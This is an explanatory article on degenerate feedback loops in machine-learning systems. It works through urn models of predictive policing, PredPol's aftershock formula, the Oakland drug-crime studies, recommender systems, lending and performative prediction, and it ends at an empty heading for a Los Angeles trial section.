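# Degenerate feedback loops in recommender systems and predictive policing

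## What happens when a model's decisions select its next training data

Organisations usually train a machine-learning model on past records, use it to make decisions, and *retrain* it once new records have come in. In many applications, the decisions also determine which new records exist. A police department logs the offences that officers come across on the streets they patrol. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. A *feedback loop* occurs when a system's decisions affect the data on which its operators later retrain it. The loop is *degenerate* if coverage narrows over successive rounds, or if errors grow or persist. *Coverage* is the share of places, items or cases about which the system still receives informative data. Predictive policing and recommender systems recur throughout the research.

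Place-based predictive policing uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) described this as the most popular form of predictive policing at the time, with suppliers including PredPol, HunchLab and IBM. The records can include *discovered incidents*, which officers observe themselves, and *reported incidents*, which residents or victims report to the police. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the system sent officers. In one of the paper's simplest mathematical models, which leaves out reported incidents, a slight difference in crime between two districts eventually leads the system to send every patrol to one of them.

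Recommender systems choose which films, songs, news items or products to show a user. In the basic design described by De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, a model scores each item by estimating how likely the user is to click, watch or buy it, and the platform shows the items with the highest scores. Most platforms train on what users do, such as their purchases and viewing time, rather than on explicit ratings. It is therefore unclear whether a user who never watched a film dislikes it or never came across it. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, point out that live platforms also retrain regularly on behaviour that earlier recommendations influenced.

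### The cycle in a small example

Suppose a video service can offer two films to a large group of similar viewers. Of the viewers who start each film, 50 per cent finish film A and 60 per cent finish film B. The service does not know these rates, so it tries each film on ten viewers. By bad luck, six finish A and four finish B.

The service now offers A to the next hundred viewers, and about fifty finish it. It adds these results to its data and retrains, which here means recomputing two averages. A's average falls from 0.60 to 56 out of 110, or 0.51, while B's stays at 0.40 because none of these viewers were offered it. So the service offers A to the next hundred viewers as well, and to the hundred after that. The estimate for A approaches the true value of 0.50, but the estimate for B is never corrected. The service loses about ten finished films per hundred viewers, and nothing in the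 incoming data looks wrong because the predictions about A keep coming true.

The service made a *greedy choice* each time, taking whatever currently looked best. It received *selective feedback*, meaning that it saw outcomes only for the cases it had chosen. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) describes it in terms of evaluation in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, where the data available for judging a decision system came from the same system that one hopes to improve. The *propensity* of a case is the probability that the system chose to observe it. After the trial, A's propensity was 1 and B's was 0.

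*Exploration* means choosing some cases that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. Suppose the service offers B to one viewer in ten, at random. Of the next hundred viewers, ninety get A and about forty-five finish it, and ten get B and about six finish it. The averages are now 0.51 for A and 0.50 for B. After another hundred viewers they are 0.505 and 0.533, and the service switches to B, the better film. These are expected counts, so luck could delay the switch. Exploration did little harm here, because the neglected film happened to be better and a dull evening is a small loss. A lender risks more, because exploring means lending to somebody the model expects to default.

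### Four conditions for a degenerate loop

Feedback loops are common and many do no harm. A degenerate one meets four conditions at once:

1. The system's decisions determine what anyone observes.
2. Those observations go into retraining.
3. No independent data is strong enough to correct the model.
4. Over the rounds, coverage narrows, or errors grow or persist.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases in Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) includes a type of loop in which a case and its outcome enter the training data only if the decision was favourable. If the outcome is recorded whatever the decision was, the data set grows but there is no loop of this type.

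The third condition is a matter of degree. Suppose some viewers find film B by themselves. If one viewer finishes it, its average rises from 0.40 to 0.45, which is still below A's true rate of 0.50, so nothing changes. If ten viewers find it and six finish, B's average reaches 0.50, and twenty viewers with the same completion rate would put B ahead. Outside data therefore has to be plentiful as well as independent, and the amount needed depends on how much data the system already has about the neglected cases.

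The fourth condition is needed separately because a loop can also repair errors. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender that at first underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The clicks that followed its recommendations removed the bias within 50,000 steps. In a different loop they simulated, users who received no recommendations left the platform, and newcomers tended to belong to whichever group was already larger. One group shrank from 504 of about 1,000 users to 89 after 10,000 steps and stayed at that size. The system had reached a steady state, so stability alone is not evidence that a loop is harmless.

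### A skewed view or a changed world

Degenerate loops are of two kinds. In the first, the world stays fixed, but the system is trained on a skewed sample of it. Film B's quality, for instance, stayed the same throughout the example. Chaney and colleagues gave their simulated users fixed tastes, so any change in what those users chose came from the recommendations and the retraining.

In the second family, the system changes the people or places it measures. Pagan and colleagues give several examples: recommended news can shift a reader's opinions, a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score, and a high interest rate makes default more likely. Their example of a shrinking group of users fits less neatly, since no individual's tastes changed, but it belongs here too because the platform changed the population that supplied its data.

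Enough observations of the neglected cases will reveal the truth about them if the system's decisions don't change the world it measures. But if they do, even a perfect random sample describes the world as it is now, including the system's effects on it.

A single application can contain both reinforcing and self-correcting feedback. In predictive policing, patrols discover crime where they go, which raises the recorded count in that district and attracts more patrols. Patrols may also deter crime, which lowers the count and sends later patrols elsewhere. A diagram of the loop doesn't show which effect is larger in a given city.

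### Related problems

Sampling bias can occur without a feedback loop. A telephone survey misses people without telephones, but this year's answers do not cause next year's survey to miss more of them. A useful check for a loop is whether the records would have been different under another model. If not, the sample may still be badly biased, but the model is not sustaining the bias.

A second related practice is training on a model's own outputs as if they were real data. In a selective-feedback loop, every recorded outcome, such as someone finishing film A or repaying a loan, did happen. Credit analysts sometimes also fill in outcomes for the applicants they refused, a practice called reject inference. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a classic version in which the current model scores the refused applicants, a fixed cut-off turns each score into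 "would repay" or "would default", and the next model trains on those labels. An error in the first model can then appear in the training data as evidence that the model was right. The data also seem to cover more applicants, although nobody has learnt anything about the ones who were refused. Kozodoi and colleagues designed a more careful version and still judged that reject inference has only modest potential to improve credit models.

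Performative prediction is easy to confuse with a degenerate loop. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use the term in *Performative Prediction* for predictions that influence the outcome they are predicting. Formally, releasing a model with parameters θ produces a data distribution D(θ), and the model's *performative risk* is its average loss on D(θ), not on the data from before its release.

*Performative Prediction* includes an example in which a coin's bias depends on the forecast and on a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, the model forecasts ½ + θX, and ε measures how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. If μ = 0.2 and forecasts had no effect, the best θ would be 0.2. If ε = 0.2 instead, retraining on tosses made under θ gives a new value of 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from 0.2, successive rounds produce 0.24, 0.248, 0.2496 and so on towards 0.25. At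 0.25 the model is *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining returns the same model. For X = +1 it then forecasts a 75 per cent chance of heads, which matches how often heads come up.

The error can be lower than it is at the stable point, θ = 0.25. At θ = ⅓, the forecast is 83 per cent and the true rate is 77 per cent, so the model is slightly wrong, but its average squared error is 0.183, against 0.1875 at the stable point. The error falls because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this way of reducing error *steering*, as opposed to *learning*, in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the original paper.

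Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε bounds how far the data shift when the parameters change by one unit, γ measures how strongly the loss curves as the parameters change, and β measures how fast the loss's gradient changes as the data change. If the theorem's conditions don't hold, retraining can fail to converge.

Performative prediction doesn't require selective feedback. In the coin example, the modeller sees every toss, and retraining brings the forecasts into line with the outcomes. Performative prediction therefore belongs to the second family of mechanisms, and it need not make a loop degenerate, though it can still lead to bad outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data gathered at such a point never contradict the model, even if a better one exists. Perdomo (2025),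 in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, later proved that accurate prediction of social events is always possible, however the predictions influence the data, and that such predictions are often undesirable. Measurement lags well behind the theory. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, knew of no data set built by releasing a series of models and recording how a real population responded to each.

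### A forecaster, a lender and a navigation app

A weather forecaster does not meet the first condition, because forecasts affect neither the rain nor whether gauges record it. The forecaster may retrain the model every day and still repeat the same mistake for years, but the cause is a poor model or poor instruments. The forecaster would meet the condition if the weather service sent observers only to places where it expected rain. Forecasts of dry weather would then go unchecked, even though forecasts would still have no effect on the weather.

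The lender is the clearest case of a loop that can degenerate. It sees repayment only on loans it granted, and it meets the first two conditions if it retrains only on those loans. When it lends to someone who defaults, the default enters the data and the next model can account for it, but when it refuses someone who would have repaid, there is no record of the mistake.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how inaccurate a model can become when it is retrained only on the applicants it accepted, even if lending decisions have no effect on the population. The proof uses an artificial population in which, put in terms of loans, everyone would repay. Ninety per cent are of type −1 and 10 per cent of type +1. The model has one parameter θ, between 0 and a maximum B. It estimates an applicant's chance of repaying as σ(θx), where x is the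 type and σ is the logistic function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The lender accepts anyone whose score θx is zero or more. With repayment data on everybody, the best available θ is 0, and everybody gets a loan. But if θ starts anywhere above 0, only type +1 gets loans. They all repay, and retraining on their loans pushes θ up to B. If B is 3, the model then gives type −1 a 5 per cent chance of repaying, when the true figure is 100 per cent. The set-up is contrived, since a model with this single parameter cannot predict that everyone will repay. It shows how large the gap between predicted and true repayment rates can be, but gives little indication of its size at an actual bank.

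Whether a real lender meets the third condition depends on what other information it has. Kozodoi and colleagues had micro-lending data that included loans approved at random, which represent the whole pool of applicants. Few earlier studies had similar data. Without such a sample, the lender also has trouble noticing the problem, because testing the model on accepted applicants overstates its performance. If the lender charges risky applicants more and this drives some of them into default, a mechanism of the second family operates alongside the first.

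A navigation app changes the traffic it predicts. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a crowd leaving a concert while an accident partly blocks the main road. The app recommends a small country road, everybody takes it, and it jams, which makes the prediction wrong. But the jam shows up in the travel times, the next recommendation can take account of it, and traffic probably settles into a new balance within hours. The app's developers also have plenty of historical data on how long such roads take in heavy traffic. The third condition is therefore not met, and usually neither is the fourth, although recommendations could swing back and forth between the two roads for a while. The exception would be a lane that only the app's users drive. If the app once overestimates the travel time there and stops sending anyone, it has no new journeys from which to correct the estimate, as with film B.

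## Counting crime only where police are sent

Ensign and colleagues represented predictive policing with an urn model, a standard tool in probability theory for processes in which past outcomes change future chances. In this model, they found that a slight difference in crime between districts eventually sends every patrol to one of them. Most of the model's behaviour can be worked out by hand.

### One officer and two areas

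A police force has one officer and two areas, A and B. Its crime records are balls in an urn, one for each past incident, and each ball carries the label of the area where the incident happened. Every day the force goes through the same steps:

1. It draws a ball at random, reads the label and puts the ball back.
2. It sends the officer to the area on the label.
3. If the officer finds crime there, the force adds one ball with the same label. If not, the urn stays as it was.

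An area's propensity on any day is therefore its share of the balls. The officer finds crime at the visited area's true rate, and patrols do not affect that rate. Residents report nothing, so nobody learns anything about the other area that day. The area with fewer balls still gets some visits, so the rule is not greedy and the model includes a fair amount of exploration.

Eggenberger and Pólya introduced the urn in 1923 as a simple model of a contagious disease, according to *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (Renlund, 2010). Each infected patient a doctor meets makes the next patient more likely to be infected, just as each ball added for area A makes another visit to A more likely.

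### When the areas are identical

Suppose crime is equally common in both areas and the urn starts with one ball for each. If the officer first finds crime in A, A has two of the three balls and a 67 per cent chance of the next visit. Of the first three finds, the number in A can be zero, one, two or three, each with a probability of one quarter. A's share of the balls eventually settles, because one more ball hardly changes it once the urn holds many, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent.

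With n_A and n_B balls at the start, the long-run share of patrols going to A is a draw from the Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution. The distribution covers the numbers from 0 to 1, has mean n_A/(n_A + n_B), and narrows as the starting counts rise. Visits on which the officer finds nothing slow the process down but don't change this distribution.

Ensign and colleagues took starting counts from Oakland, California, where one area had 609 recorded incidents and another had 379. If the two areas are identical, the first area's long-run share of patrols follows a Beta(609, 379) distribution, with a mean of 61.6 per cent and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The share stays near its starting value because an area that gets 61.6 per cent of the visits also gets, on average, 61.6 per cent of the newly recorded incidents. The original imbalance may have come from a past difference in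 policing, and the new data will never correct it.

The number of balls added at each draw affects the spread of the long-run share but not its average. Renlund gives the distribution as Beta(n_A/m, n_B/m) when each draw adds m balls. With four balls per visit, the standard deviation for the Oakland counts doubles to about 3.1 percentage points, while the average stays at 61.6 per cent.

### When one area has slightly more crime

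Now let a visit to A add a balls on average and a visit to B add b balls. Write x for A's share of the balls and T for the total. A visit to A happens with probability x and raises A's share by about a(1 − x)/T. A visit to B happens with probability 1 − x and lowers A's share by about bx/T. The expected change per visit is the difference:

(a − b) · x(1 − x) / T

If a and b are equal, the expected change in A's share is zero, as in Oakland with identical areas. If a is larger, A's share is expected to rise from any value strictly between 0 and 1. Renlund proves that the share then converges to 1 if the additions are fixed and both starting counts are above zero. May and Flournoy (2009), in *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn*, give the same limit for random additions, which fits the case where an officer finds crime on only some visits.

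If officers find crime on 11 per cent of visits to A and 10 per cent of visits to B, A's share of patrols approaches 100 per cent over time. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 52.4 per cent to A and 47.6 per cent to B. The starting counts, which decided the outcome when the rates were equal, do not affect this limit.

Whether that limit is a failure depends on what the patrols are for. May and Flournoy study the urn as a design for clinical trials, where a ball stands for a treatment and good responses add balls. That design is meant to send nearly all later patients to the better treatment. A force that wanted only to catch as many offenders as possible would also want its one officer in A every day, as long as extra visits there kept succeeding 11 per cent of the time. In *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018) point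 out that Ensign and colleagues implicitly treat patrols in proportion to crime as fair. Elzayn and colleagues prefer a standard under which somebody who commits an offence is equally likely to be caught in any district. Sending nearly every patrol to one area fails both standards and leaves the force with records that vastly exaggerate a one-point difference in crime.

### How long the takeover takes

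A limit gives no indication of when it arrives. The speed follows from the growth rates of the two counts. On an average day A gains xa balls, which is a fraction a/T of its existing count. B grows by a fraction b/T. B's percentage growth is thus always b/a times A's, and this makes B's count proportional to A's count raised to the power b/a. Dividing by A's count gives the ratio of the losing area to the winning one:

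(B's count) / (A's count) ∝ (A's count)^−(1 − b/a)

The calculation leaves out randomness, but the result still holds when randomness is included. Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* includes a proof that the corresponding ratio in an urn with fixed additions converges to a non-zero constant, and May and Flournoy prove the corresponding result for random additions.

At rates of 11 and 10 per cent, the exponent is 1 − 10/11, or one eleventh. For the ratio to fall to a tenth, A's count has to grow by a factor of 10^11, or a hundred billion. Two areas that start with 500 balls each would reach a ratio of ten to one only after about 50 trillion incidents in A. If officers there found a thousand incidents a day, this would take well over a hundred million years.

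Larger differences in crime rates have a faster effect. If A has twice B's crime, A's count needs to grow only a hundredfold for B's count to fall tenfold relative to A's. The Oakland rates lie in between. Ensign and colleagues used 3.69 incidents a day for the first area and 2.82 for the second, so the first area's count would have to grow by a factor of about 17,000.

The loop can still do harm at this slow pace, because it corrects a bad start just as slowly. Suppose the Oakland area with 609 records has the lower rate, 10 per cent, and the area with 379 has the higher, 11 per cent. The second area's count eventually overtakes the first's, but on the average path one officer making one visit a day would need about 3,600 years to bring the two level. For any period that matters to a city, the old records determine where the patrols go, much as they do when the areas are identical. Over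 a thousand visits at these rates, luck changes the shares by more than the difference in crime does.

### Discarding old records

Police forces have good reason to give recent crime more weight, since an address burgled last week is more likely to be burgled next week than one burgled ten years ago. A simple way to do this in the urn model is to remove each ball with some small probability every day. This speeds up the feedback loop, although one might expect it to help by making the force gradually forget a biased history.

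Each day A's count grows by a fraction a/T and B's by a fraction b/T. Decay removes the same fraction from both, so it doesn't affect the ratio between them, which still moves in A's favour at the rate (a − b)/T. But decay does keep T small. Without it, T grows as the urn fills, and each new find changes the ratio less.

With the Oakland counts and rates, one visit a day adds an average of 3.69 balls if it is to the first area or 2.82 if it is to the second. On the average path without decay, the total grows from 988 balls to about 4,400 in 1,000 days, and the first area's share rises from 61.6 to about 70 per cent. If each ball vanishes with probability 0.01 a day, the total falls to about 350 and stays near that level, while the first area's share reaches about 94 per cent over the same period. Patrols in proportion to crime would send 56.7 per cent of visits to the first area.

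Those figures describe averages, and individual runs vary around them. When Ensign and colleagues simulated their model, it also produced the runaway pattern, with police returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

May and Flournoy prove that the urn without decay keeps drawing both colours forever, so police keep visiting even the losing area, though less and less often. Decay removes this safeguard, because an area can lose its last ball, and the force then never visits it again, whatever its crime rate. This can happen even to the area with more crime. At finding rates of 11 and 10 per cent and a decay of 1 per cent a day, the urn would hold only about ten balls, and chance would strongly influence which area dropped out.

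A more realistic simulation gives some support to the point about memory. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols using real crime records from Baltimore. One method smooths past incidents into a map of crime density and sends officers to the densest places. When the map used only the last month of records, patrols became more unequally spread across neighbourhoods in six of eight scenarios. When it used a year or more, this happened in three of eight. The underlying crime also moved around during the 300 days, so the effect of memory is harder to isolate than in the urn.

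### Adding the incidents that residents report

So far the force has learned about crime only from its officer. Suppose residents of both areas also report crime every day at its true rate, and the force gives a reported incident the same weight as a discovered one. The average number of balls added each day is then:

| Officer goes to | Balls added for A | Balls added for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2a | b |
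| B | a | 2b |

This is the model's *replacement matrix*. The visited area has its crime counted twice, once from the officer and once from residents, and the other area has it counted once. Renlund's general formula for the expected movement of the share then gives a quadratic, and patrols settle where it equals zero:

(b − a)x² − 2bx + a = 0

The left-hand side is positive at x = 0, where it equals a, and negative at x = 1, where it equals −b. It therefore has exactly one root between 0 and 1, and the patrols converge to that root from any starting counts. (The solution that Ensign and colleagues print has its sign set for the case where B has more crime.)

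If the areas are identical, the root is one half. Including reported incidents therefore corrects the case in which the Oakland counts fixed one area's share of patrols at about 62 per cent, but it does so slowly. The share's excess over one half shrinks in proportion to the urn's total count raised to the power −2/3, so the count has to grow about fortyfold to reduce the excess from 11.6 percentage points to one.

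The correction is only partial when the areas have different crime rates. With 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, the first area has 56.7 per cent of the crime but ends with 59.9 per cent of patrols. In another pair, the first area has 61.0 per cent of the crime and ends with 65.9 per cent of patrols. The first area no longer takes over, but its share of patrols still exceeds its share of crime by three to five percentage points. Ensign and colleagues also conclude that using reported incidents weakens the runaway feedback but cannot remove it entirely.

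The size of the overshoot depends on the mix of reported and discovered incidents. Victims or witnesses make about 80 per cent of crime reports and police on the scene make about 6 per cent, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). If discovered incidents make up 6 per cent of the balls added in the Oakland example, the first area settles at 57.1 per cent, less than half a percentage point too high. The overshoot is much larger for offences that residents rarely report, such as drug sales, which usually have no victim who would ring the police. If an officer's visit uncovers ten times as many incidents as residents report from the same area, the first area settles at 79 per cent.

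Both calculations assume that residents report crime equally well everywhere, which is doubtful. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* notes that police in Kensington were more likely to accept complaints from middle-class residents than from white working-class ones, and that racially mixed communities there were less willing to report crime. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) adds that trust in public institutions, access to ways of reporting and the intensity of policing may also shape official records.

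Unequal reporting can skew patrols more than the feedback loop does. If residents of the second Oakland area report only half the crime there and those of the first report all of it, the equal-weight model sends 75.5 per cent of patrols to the first. Allocating patrols by reports alone, with no discovered incidents and so no loop, would still send 72.4 per cent there. In a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, summarised by Semsar and colleagues, districts with low reporting rates also received fewer predicted hotspots regardless of their actual crime. That simulation included no patrols or discoveries, so feedback could not have caused this.

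### Which assumptions matter

The urn sends patrols in proportion to recorded crime, which is a fairly gentle version of the loop. A greedy force, which always patrols the area with the most balls, would send its officer to the 609-ball area every day, since no discovery could lower that area's count. Milder departures from proportionality also matter. Pemantle's survey discusses an urn in which three balls are drawn and the majority colour is added. If this rule decided patrols in two identical areas, an area with 61.6 per cent of the balls would have a 67.1 per cent chance of a visit. An even split would be unstable, and one area would eventually get all the patrols even though crime is equal.

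The assumption that patrols do not deter crime is harder to defend. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) compared places in a large city that received extra police because of a prediction algorithm with places that did not. Because of how the system worked, which places received them was close to accidental. The extra police reduced serious property crime. Deterred crimes do not appear in the records, and *Censored Semi-Bandits* (2019) includes this problem in a model of how to allocate patrols.

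If a patrol lowers incidents by the same percentage in whichever area the officer visits, the loop does not change, because its direction and speed depend on the ratio b/a. It does change if deterrence builds up with the number of patrols. Suppose crime in an area falls in proportion to its share of patrols, by up to 20 per cent if the officer goes there every day. With initial rates of 11 and 10 per cent, A's share of patrols then levels off at about 71 per cent, where both areas have a crime rate of 9.4 per cent and neither gains on the other. A still ends up with all the patrols if daily visits would cut crime by less than one eleventh, because it then has more crime than B even when the officer goes there every day. For the Oakland rates, the threshold is about 24 per cent. Deterrence can therefore stop the loop without any change to the algorithm if it is strong compared with the difference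 between the areas.

Accurate discovery is also a strong assumption. The urn contains no information about crime that officers miss, so patrols concentrate in the area where a visit yields more recorded incidents. Suppose officers catch everything in B, where the crime rate is 10 per cent, but only 85 per cent of crime in A, where the rate is 11 per cent. A's rate of discovery is then 9.35 per cent, so in the limit every patrol goes to B, even though it has less crime. Predictions may themselves cause such differences in detection. Semsar and colleagues note that officers tend to be more vigilant in areas flagged as high-risk, an effect their own simulation leaves out.

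The results for two areas mostly extend to more. *Multi-color Randomly Reinforced Urn for Adaptive Designs* (2008) extends the clinical-trial design to several treatments, and the best treatment's share still goes to 1 while the others' shares go to 0. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (2024) proves convergence for a broad class of urns with any finite number of colours and random additions. The growth-rate argument also applies to more than two areas, since it compares the counts of two areas at a time.

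A real city differs from the urn more in how its crime changes than in how many neighbourhoods it has. Bias grows steadily on the urn's average path, but Semsar and colleagues found that in Baltimore it could subside when crime shifted towards neighbourhoods that had received few patrols, then grow again once officers followed. They saw this in runs that included reported incidents, which can reveal a new hotspot before any officer goes there. A force that relied only on incidents discovered by its officers would not learn of the hotspot until one of them happened to visit.

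### Incidents per visit

The table follows the Oakland example through 1,000 days without decay or reported incidents, using the average path from above.

| | First area | Second area | First area's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records at the start | 609 | 379 | 61.6% |
| Visits | 670 | 330 | 67.0% |
| Incidents found | 2,473 | 930 | 72.7% |
| Records at the end | 3,082 | 1,309 | 70.2% |
| Incidents found per visit | 3.69 | 2.82 | 56.7% |

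Only the last row gives the correct division of crime. The number of incidents found is the crime rate multiplied by the number of visits, but the force treats it as the crime rate. The difference in crime between the areas therefore counts twice, once through what each visit finds and again through the extra visits prompted by earlier finds. Even if the force started with the correct split, sending 56.7 per cent of patrols to the first area, that area would supply 63.1 per cent of the incidents found, and the records would begin to lead the force away from that split.

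PredPol adapted its method from earthquake models, but earthquake forecasting avoids the problem because its instruments don't move to where the last earthquake was. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports Haskins's observation that seismographs are everywhere and detect an earthquake wherever it happens. If every area were observed equally, dividing each area's count by its number of observations would not change how the areas compare. Patrols are unequal by design, so a raw count reflects both crime and police effort.

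Dividing incidents by visits works even though the feedback loop determined where officers went. May and Flournoy show that the average response to each treatment converges to its true value, although the share of patients receiving the worse treatment falls towards zero. What an officer finds on a visit to B does not depend on why the ball for B was drawn, so the visits to B are a fair sample of it. However, the method needs enough visits, and an area gets none once it has lost its last ball. The force also needs to record its patrols. The initial counts of 609 and 379 incidents cannot be turned into rates because they come without a count of the visits behind them.

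Simple division also assumes that each visit or officer adds the same number of detections, which stops being true when several officers work in one place. Semsar and colleagues assume that each officer has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a given crime in the neighbourhood. One officer detects half the crimes and two detect three quarters, which is only 37.5 per cent per officer. Elzayn and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which every officer catches one offender until there are none left. If both districts have four offenders, ten officers in the first catch four and two officers in the second catch two. Arrests per officer are 0.4 and 1, so the second district looks two and a half times as bad. Since the first district had more officers than arrests, it must have had exactly four offenders, while the second had at least two. Elzayn and colleagues' learning algorithm uses the number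 of officers sent to tell exact counts from minimums. They prove that it overcomes the loop if daily crime follows a known type of distribution, such as the Poisson, and only the average has to be learned.

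## Does predictive policing feed itself?

In the urn model, patrols drift away from the true distribution of crime because the force learns only from its own officers. Whether commercial software causes the same drift depends on its formula, the records departments feed into it and how officers use its predictions. Most of the evidence concerns PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed and released in 2011. The news organisation The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions, after the company had renamed itself Geolitica.

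### PredPol's aftershock formula

PredPol divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and estimates a crime rate for each one. Ensign and colleagues give the rate for box r at time t as:

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ_r is the box's background rate. The sum runs over every earlier recorded incident in the box, and t_i is the time of incident i. Each incident immediately raises the predicted rate by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. Over all later days, the increase totals θ, the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers in the model. The idea of aftershocks in crime is that burglars return to the same area and one gang attack provokes another.

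Suppose μ_r is 0.02 incidents a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 a day. A burglary raises the prediction from 0.02 to 0.05. A week later, about half the increase is left, so the prediction is 0.035, and a second burglary would raise it to 0.065. For each shift, officers receive a map of the boxes with the highest predictions.

The formula has no term for how often police visited a box. An offence that an officer discovers raises the prediction as much as one that a resident reports. The increase from a single incident fades within weeks, so one chance discovery cannot keep patrols in a place for long. Repeated discoveries can, because they also raise the background rate, which the software estimates from the same records. PredPol suggested training on two to five years of data, according to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and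 Chouldechova, 2021).

The argument that such software feeds itself has five premises:

1. Police records reflect where police look, as well as where crime happens.
2. The software's predictions follow those records.
3. Officers go where the software predicts crime.
4. Their presence creates new records, and these re-enter the training data.
5. No outside data corrects the result.

Recorded incidents are the only input to PredPol's formula, so its predictions must follow the records. Whether the other premises hold depends on the type of crime and on what a particular police department does.

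### Drug crime in Oakland

Testing whether police records reflect where police look requires a measure of crime that does not come from the police. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) estimated drug use in Oakland by combining a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents matching the city's demographics, with a 2011 national health survey that asked people about drug use. The estimates showed drug users throughout the city, roughly in line with population density. In the 2010 police data, however, West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard, two areas with mainly non-white and poor residents, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas elsewhere.

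Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each part of the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. It would also have targeted poor households disproportionately. According to the survey, drug use was about equally common across these racial groups. The predictions therefore reproduced the geographic pattern in the police records and missed the wider spread of drug use.

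That exercise had no feedback loop, because no simulated officer acted on the predictions. To add one, Lum and Isaac increased observed crimes by 20 per cent wherever the algorithm sent police each day, and included the extra crimes in the next day's training data. The gap between the predicted crime rates of targeted and untargeted places then grew more than it did without the extra crimes.

The size of that effect follows largely from the assumption. The extra crimes are a fixed proportion of those already in the Oakland data, so a place with 100 recorded drug crimes in a year would have at most about 120, even if police targeted it every day. It would then rank above a neighbouring place with 110 recorded crimes and no targeting. The simulated loop gives targeted places a lasting advantage of up to 20 per cent, which is enough to protect an undeserved lead but far too little for one place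 to take over completely, as happens in the urn model. Lum and Isaac chose 20 per cent for illustration and did not measure it.

PredPol objected that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data did include crime reports that led to no arrest, and that the article had simplified its description of the data. The article used drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check on it, but its argument applies to any records that depend on police attention. Lum also answered the criticism that the map of drug users places people at home although they may take drugs elsewhere. She noted that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that research suggests most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at parties and clubs.

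The reply about arrests is only partly convincing. Victims seldom report drug offences, so a file of drug incidents consists mostly of offences that police discovered themselves, even if some led to no arrest. The Oakland data support the premise that records follow police attention for drug crime, where this is especially likely, but they provide little evidence about burglary or car theft.

However, The Markup found that four departments used PredPol for drug crime between 2018 and 2021: Boone County in Indiana, Niles in Illinois, Piscataway in New Jersey and Clovis in California. Piscataway alone received nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions. The company's chief executive said that it advises clients against this use because officers have so much discretion over drug offences, but lets each client decide. Piscataway's police chief could not recall any such advice.

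### PredPol trained on its own patrols

Ensign and colleagues simulated a full feedback loop with the code and data from the Oakland study. On each simulated day, PredPol trained on the previous 180 days of incidents and predicted a crime rate for each of two regions. Police then went to one region, chosen with probability equal to its share of the predicted crime, and whatever they found there entered the training data. The researchers ran this one-year simulation 300 times.

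The predictions did not settle at the regions' true shares of crime. They varied widely from run to run, and this remained a problem when the training data also included a large number of incidents that residents had reported. (A corrected version did better, as the section "Ways to correct or prevent the loop" explains.)

The training window helps explain the variation. In the version without residents' reports, the original Oakland records had dropped out of the window after 180 days, so for the second half of the year PredPol was learning only from what its own patrols had found. A department that used a window of two to five years, as the company suggested, would have kept its old records longer. Its predictions would probably have changed more slowly, but any bias in those records would also have lasted longer.

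A 2022 simulation by Chapman and colleagues, summarised by Semsar and colleagues, is a cleaner test because it includes a version without feedback. Chapman and colleagues spread artificial crimes at random over a map, so that no place was worse than another, and sent police to the ten places that PredPol ranked highest. After 48 days, clear hot spots had formed in the data. When they removed the feedback, no hot spots appeared. Semsar and colleagues point out that the limited number of officers may have contributed as much as the algorithm, since any rule that sends police to only ten places will produce records mainly from those ten. Under either explanation, patrols that generate their own records are enough to create hot spots in the data when no place has more crime than another.

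In all these simulations, the researchers assumed that officers go where the software sends them and that their visits produce new records. Only field evidence can show whether this happens.

### The Los Angeles trial

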